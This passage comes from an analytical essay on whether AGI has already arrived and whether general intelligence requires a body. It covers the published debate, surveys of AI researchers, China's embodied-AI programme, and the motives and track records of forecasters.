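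The results also don't show that a system can do what most people find easy. In the 2022 interview LeCun said that people are terrible at chess and Go. The best Go players had thought they were two or three stones behind perfect play, but they were nine or ten behind. Mathematicians had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, which shows how hard it is for people but not how well a system will judge a staircase or learn an employer's habits.

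### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, months before these proofs, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI was already here. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the same claim before them. It compared earlier language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later computers were far better.

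Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by breadth and depth. A system must have abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and perform strongly in each. It doesn't have to be perfect, do everything, work like a human brain or surpass people, since no individual person meets all those standards. Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

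- *Turing-test level.* The system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.
- *Expert level.* The system wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- *Superhuman level.* The system makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

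They concluded that the leading models had met the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because very few people meet it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis now gives AI a good claim to the third as well, at least in mathematics.

Chen and colleagues reject the requirement of a body, which they treat as one of many features that people have because of how they evolved. Their example of Stephen Hawking is weak, but their argument from tiers of tasks doesn't depend on it. If general intelligence means strong performance on these tasks, and a system without a body performs strongly on them, then general intelligence doesn't require a body. A critic has to reject the definition or find an important task on which such systems fail.

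Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues confuse good test scores with intelligence. They say that companies can train models on material very similar to the tests, and that the models may then do badly in real situations that differ only slightly. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that the models were not relying on it. The same models became unstable after small changes to the questions.

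They also argue that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This fits Haugeland's worry that a computer doesn't care whether it is right. Developers can also measure this tendency and try to train it away.

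Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. That estimate is itself a forecast, and it relies on judgements about what earlier systems could do, so it can't show what the systems of 2026 can do.

Very little of this rests on embodiment. Their main complaints are about reliability, flexibility and handling unfamiliar situations, and a robot could fail at all three. The argument is closer to the objection about intentionality, since it distinguishes producing the right output from producing it by the right process. Unlike Searle, though, they expect the difference to show up in mistakes.

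*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) puts more weight on understanding. Salvaggio argues that engineers built language models to produce the signs of thought, so treating those signs as proof of thought is circular. He doubts that a model writing about police brutality could stand in for someone who has felt a baton in the back. But he accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. A proof in Lean likewise passes only if every step is valid, however convincing it sounds. His objection is therefore strongest where people must judge the quality of the result themselves.

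### Moving the goalposts and redefining AGI

Chen and colleagues say sceptics hold views that "retreat before each new success, always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". Their critics accuse them of redefining AGI.

The first charge is fair against some claims. Bender and Koller said that no pure language model could do a simple sum, but one soon did. Dropping a test can be reasonable if it turns out to have measured the wrong thing. Chess, for example, was a poor test of general intelligence, as Deep Blue showed. But the theory that predicted failure should still lose credibility. Suppose a critic's theory implied a 5 per cent chance that a text-only model would learn to add, and a rival theory implied a 50 per cent chance. If the model learns, the odds of the critic's theory against its rival should fall to a tenth of their previous value, even if the critic now thinks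 addition was a bad test.

Bender and Koller also hedged in advance about translation. They wrote that accurate translation by a model trained on the two languages only separately would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead mean that translation doesn't require understanding. If both success and failure fit the theory, the test cannot count in its favour.

The charge does not apply to every sceptic. Searle never named a task that a computer would fail. Harnad's standard, a robot that talks and acts indistinguishably from a person, has stayed much the same for decades. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and they trace this to a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. That definition gives an agent π the score

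Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. The agent has to act and observe, but it needs no physical body. However, nobody can calculate K in general, and the formula has no pass mark. A critic who appeals to this standard without setting a threshold can always say that a system is not yet general enough.

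Enthusiasts have changed their standards too. Brooks points out that "self-driving car" once meant a car that needed no human help and now means a taxi with remote staff. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from general intelligence to AGI as if the two terms meant the same thing. Many people, however, use "AGI" for a system that can take over most human work. A model could match an individual person's general intelligence in Chen's sense and still be unable to learn a job over several months.

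Chen and colleagues could reply that it was companies that changed the meaning of AGI. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders judge AGI by profitability and demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of a person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also reject economic definitions. The two sides disagree mainly about how reliable and adaptable a system must be, and neither has given a numerical threshold.

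Marcus, one of the strongest critics of the claim that AGI has arrived, co-wrote a definition that also leaves out the body, so that omission, at least, was not a trick by enthusiasts.

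## Who holds these views, and why

Few researchers count a body as part of what they mean by intelligence. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, in fields including language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience. They listed ten possible criteria of intelligence, each with a short definition, and asked which were relevant to the respondents' own use of the word. They also asked which ones current language models lacked. The table gives the answers for six of the ten:

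| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Embodiment ranked last of the ten criteria for relevance, and it was the only one that more people considered missing than relevant. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent thought that models lack a body but did not consider a body relevant to intelligence. Although ChatGPT has no body, 47 per cent did not list embodiment as missing. Perhaps some of them left it out because they thought it irrelevant.

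The definitions probably affected the answers. Højer and colleagues defined embodiment as being situated in a physical environment, whereas interaction could be with a physical or virtual one. About twice as many people chose interaction, so some of them may think intelligence requires acting in an environment, but not necessarily a physical one. The survey also covered only what people mean by "intelligence". Someone could leave embodiment out of that definition and still believe that nobody will build AGI without giving it a body, so the 23 per cent figure is weak evidence about the practical claim.

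Doubts about current models were much more common than the belief that intelligence involves a body. About 71 per cent of respondents did not consider the models intelligent, and more than half said the models lacked generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, the three criteria respondents chose most often.

Højer and colleagues also asked about understanding, which is closer to the intentionality objection, and let respondents decide what the word meant. Only about a third said current models lacked it. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split evenly on whether a text-only model could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The two surveys had different questions and respondents, but the results suggest that the view that models understand nothing has become less common.

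### Who answered the questions about embodiment

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about embodiment more directly. For a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers and received 475 responses to a survey of the wider community. Two thirds of the respondents worked or studied mainly at universities, and just over half were in North America.

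Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and 31 per cent (about 147 people) chose embodied AI. Of these, 75 per cent agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. When asked whether research on embodied AI requires robots or can use simulated worlds, 52 per cent said robotics is useful and 20 per cent said it is essential.

People who work on robots are more likely to answer questions about robots and to think that robots matter. Of those who answered, 74 per cent said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their own research. About 23 per cent of all 475 respondents said that embodiment is important, and about 6 per cent said that robotics is essential. The true shares could be higher, because some people who skipped the questions may have agreed but been more interested in another topic.

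Calling embodiment "important" is also a much weaker claim than calling it "necessary". Someone might call it important because the world needs better robots, whatever they think about chatbots. The question about whether robotics is essential was about research on embodied AI, so even the 20 per cent were not saying that AGI needs a robot.

Alan Mackworth, an early advocate of robot soccer as a challenge for AI, chaired the report's chapter on embodiment. According to the chapter, systems that only watch or read typically learn which things go together, while embodied ones can test what causes what. But it describes embodiment as "a sufficient basis for achieving that ability but not strictly necessary". The chapter also finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building embodied agents that perform as well as people or better, so its support for embodiment is not an objection to AGI.

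### What 76 per cent of respondents doubted

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents to the AAAI survey thought scaling up existing AI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This is the survey's best-known result, but it does not directly concern embodiment.

Journalists made the survey result sound more specific or more dramatic than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that respondents were doubtful about scaling large language models in particular, but the question covered current approaches in general. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the view to a "panel of hundreds", apparently confusing the panel of 24 with the survey respondents. A critic who already thinks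 that AI needs a body could easily read these headlines as agreement.

Many respondents seem to have favoured a different remedy, symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered a question about it, 61.8 per cent thought that human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* likewise reports that most members wanted a large role for this older kind of AI. Dreyfus and Brooks, who developed their arguments about the body largely as reasons to abandon symbolic AI, would have agreed with these respondents that something was missing but rejected their remedy.

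According to The Decoder's summary, the shortcomings the panel lists include long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Only the last clearly suggests a need for a body, though a critic could argue that acting in the world would also help with causal reasoning.

Someone who doubts that current methods will scale to AGI can also still expect it soon, because new methods might arrive. Despite his early forecast, Hassabis has said that AI still lacks continual learning and world models, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*.

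Both surveys closed before the robot trials and mathematical proofs of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a newer survey, from April and May 2026. It reports when three groups expected AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2030. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, and 2037 for the public. Because these tasks don't require a body, the forecasts don't show how many of the experts think AGI needs one.

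### China's embodied AI programme

The belief that a body is the way to AGI has unusually strong official support in China. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces it through government plans, scientists' statements and research papers. Beijing's city government listed embodied intelligence among new paths to explore in May 2023. In October 2024, China's national standards library published a guide to grading embodied systems whose final grade is AGI. Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report in March 2025, and in October the Communist Party's Central Committee made it a target for accelerated development.

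Embodied AI has attracted money and jobs in China. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). One district of the city has 297 companies in the field, and eight leading universities have announced plans for a degree in it.

Some Chinese scientists come close to claiming that embodiment is necessary. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called embodied intelligence "the only way" to develop AI sustainably. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin write that researchers widely regard embodied AI as either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. Others are less exclusive. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three possible paths: models trained on huge amounts of data, embodied models, and copying the brain. The neuroscientist Pu Muming thinks a language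 model could serve as a robot's brain, which resembles the plan to add a body late.

Hannas and colleagues chose these statements to illustrate a trend, so they can't show what share of Chinese researchers agree. The government's support is also weak evidence that embodiment leads to AGI, because a country with a large manufacturing industry has good reason to want better robots anyway. Researchers applying for robotics funding may also find it useful to mention AGI. Hannas and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of this work will speed up AGI and how much will only improve robots, and that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI.

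They also have an interest of their own, because they monitor Chinese AI and recommend that the United States and its allies monitor it much more closely. But anyone can check the policy documents they cite, which clearly show official support.

These scientists think AGI needs a body, or would benefit from one, which is similar to the first step of the embodiment objection. They see this as a reason to build bodies quickly, not as a reason to doubt near-term AGI. Liu Yunhao of Tsinghua University expects embodied agents to be able to perform general tasks "in the near future".

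### Neuroscientists and start-up founders

The nine neuroscientists featured in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) had mixed views on the embodiment objection. The London research institute had asked them, all past speakers at its seminars, about the rise of AI and what AI might be missing when it comes to embodiment. One might expect them to support the objection, since they study brains that evolved to control bodies and the question invites sceptical answers.

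Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University gave the clearest endorsement. He thinks AI is "certainly missing embodiment" and that putting neural networks in robots could greatly improve their understanding. Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London was torn between believing that a body is crucial to human-like general intelligence and thinking that goals and a sufficiently realistic digital world might be enough.

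Several of the others were comparing AI with the brain, not assessing what AI can achieve. Jianhua Cang of the University of Virginia compared AI to a jet, which carries far more than any bird without flying as birds do. Kishore Kuchibhotla of Johns Hopkins University said that the link between brain and movement is essential for understanding how people learn, but that such understanding is not the main goal of some AI research. Timothy Dunn of Duke University suspects that more general AI will need large amounts of several kinds of unlabelled data, such as images and sound. A system could learn from such data without acting.

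Some AI researchers have started companies to act on their doubts about language models. LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta. Transformer reports that the company aims to build world models that predict the results of actions, so that a system can compare actions before choosing one. In an early demonstration of the approach, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command, although it had never seen them before.

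The kind of model LeCun proposes could in principle also help with office work such as entering a new market, where a planner also has to predict the result of each step, so his approach is not strictly a bet on embodiment. Other founders are betting on reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the "age of scaling" has given way to another age of research, which leaves open what the research will find. These people agree that bigger language models are not enough, but they don't all agree on what is missing.

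If one of the critics' alternatives turns out to be right, the large laboratories could adopt it. Google DeepMind, for example, announced work on world models in early 2025. So even if the critics are right about language models, AGI might be delayed only by the time it takes to combine those models with something else. *Transformer* also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

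### Why sceptics might favour these arguments

An argument's soundness doesn't depend on the motives of the person making it. LeCun's company may benefit if language models stall, but anyone can check his calculation of how much visual data a four-year-old has taken in. Motives matter more when we have only someone's opinion, as in a survey. They can also make a concession more credible, as when Mackworth, who has spent decades on embodied AI, does not call a body strictly necessary in his chapter.

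Højer and colleagues found no significant difference between fields in the criteria that people chose, so their results don't support professional training as an explanation for these views. However, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, because their 303 respondents were spread over many fields. Training could still play a part, since a roboticist sees how hard it is to pick up a match and a linguist thinks about meaning all day. The fields did differ on whether current models are intelligent. About 45 per cent of cognitive scientists said yes, compared with about 14 per cent of computational linguists.

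Older researchers have also heard big promises before. AAAI's panel describes several AI "winters", periods of disappointment caused by overpromising. Many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", and people in the field learned not to speculate about the future. This fits another result from Højer and colleagues, who found that about 77 per cent of senior researchers denied that current models are intelligent, while about 56 per cent of students said they are. But senior researchers have also put more work into older methods, and students may have entered the field because the new models impressed them.

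Memories of past disappointments explain general caution better than they explain an interest in embodiment. Career stage affected how often survey respondents chose embodiment, but only because postdoctoral researchers chose it unusually rarely.

Rivalry between research programmes is another possible influence. Roboticists, symbolic AI researchers and founders of world-model companies all compete with language-model developers for money and talent, and each group tends to think that its own speciality is what AI lacks. They can still be sincere, because people usually choose to work on what they already think is important. LeCun was arguing in 2022, while still at Meta, that text could not teach a model everyday physics, so founding a world-model company can't be why he came to that view, though it may make the view harder to give up.

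Other critics worry mainly about hype. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes researchers who think it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit AI with even part of human knowledge, because people will then misjudge its limits. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest call AI systems "decoys" for psychologists who might mistake success at a task for human-like thought. They do not deny that the systems have abilities, but they object that language models learn without the grounded, social use of language through which people come to mean things.

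Someone with this worry may find the missing body a convenient example, because it is an obvious difference between a person and a chatbot, and no test score will remove it. But a difference that helps to warn users may not affect what a system can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the opposite errors of treating a model's fluency as evidence of human-like understanding and treating its lack of a body as proof that it has no access to meaning.

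### Why others might expect AGI soon

People who expect AGI soon have motives too. In Højer and colleagues' survey, only 16 per cent of the researchers said that creating intelligent technology was one of their goals. These researchers were more likely than the others to call both current and future models intelligent. Perhaps they know more about what the models can do, or optimists choose this work, or people who do it want to believe it is succeeding.

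Many of the best-known forecasts come from people who lead AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund a company that seems close to building AGI. According to Live Science, generative AI companies raised $56 billion in venture capital in 2024. AAAI's panel reports that some researchers suspect companies talk about extreme outcomes to make their work seem more significant and to distract from the harm it already does. But the panel questions whether a company benefits from saying that its technology could end humanity.

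Some people who forecast early AGI have no commercial interest in it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that leaders of AI safety organisations are unusually worried and probably also expect AGI earlier than other experts do. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 has less reason to spend a career preparing for it now. Asking roboticists about robots presents the same problem.

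Forecasting records are a better check on bias than guesses about motives. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster expects AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. The group's forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth, and too high on AI's prominence as a public issue. Caution has also led to mistakes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

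Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two people can predict next year's test scores equally well and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what those scores will lead to. Erdil, for example, has publicly argued that AGI is decades away, even though he doesn't think AI must learn as efficiently as people do.
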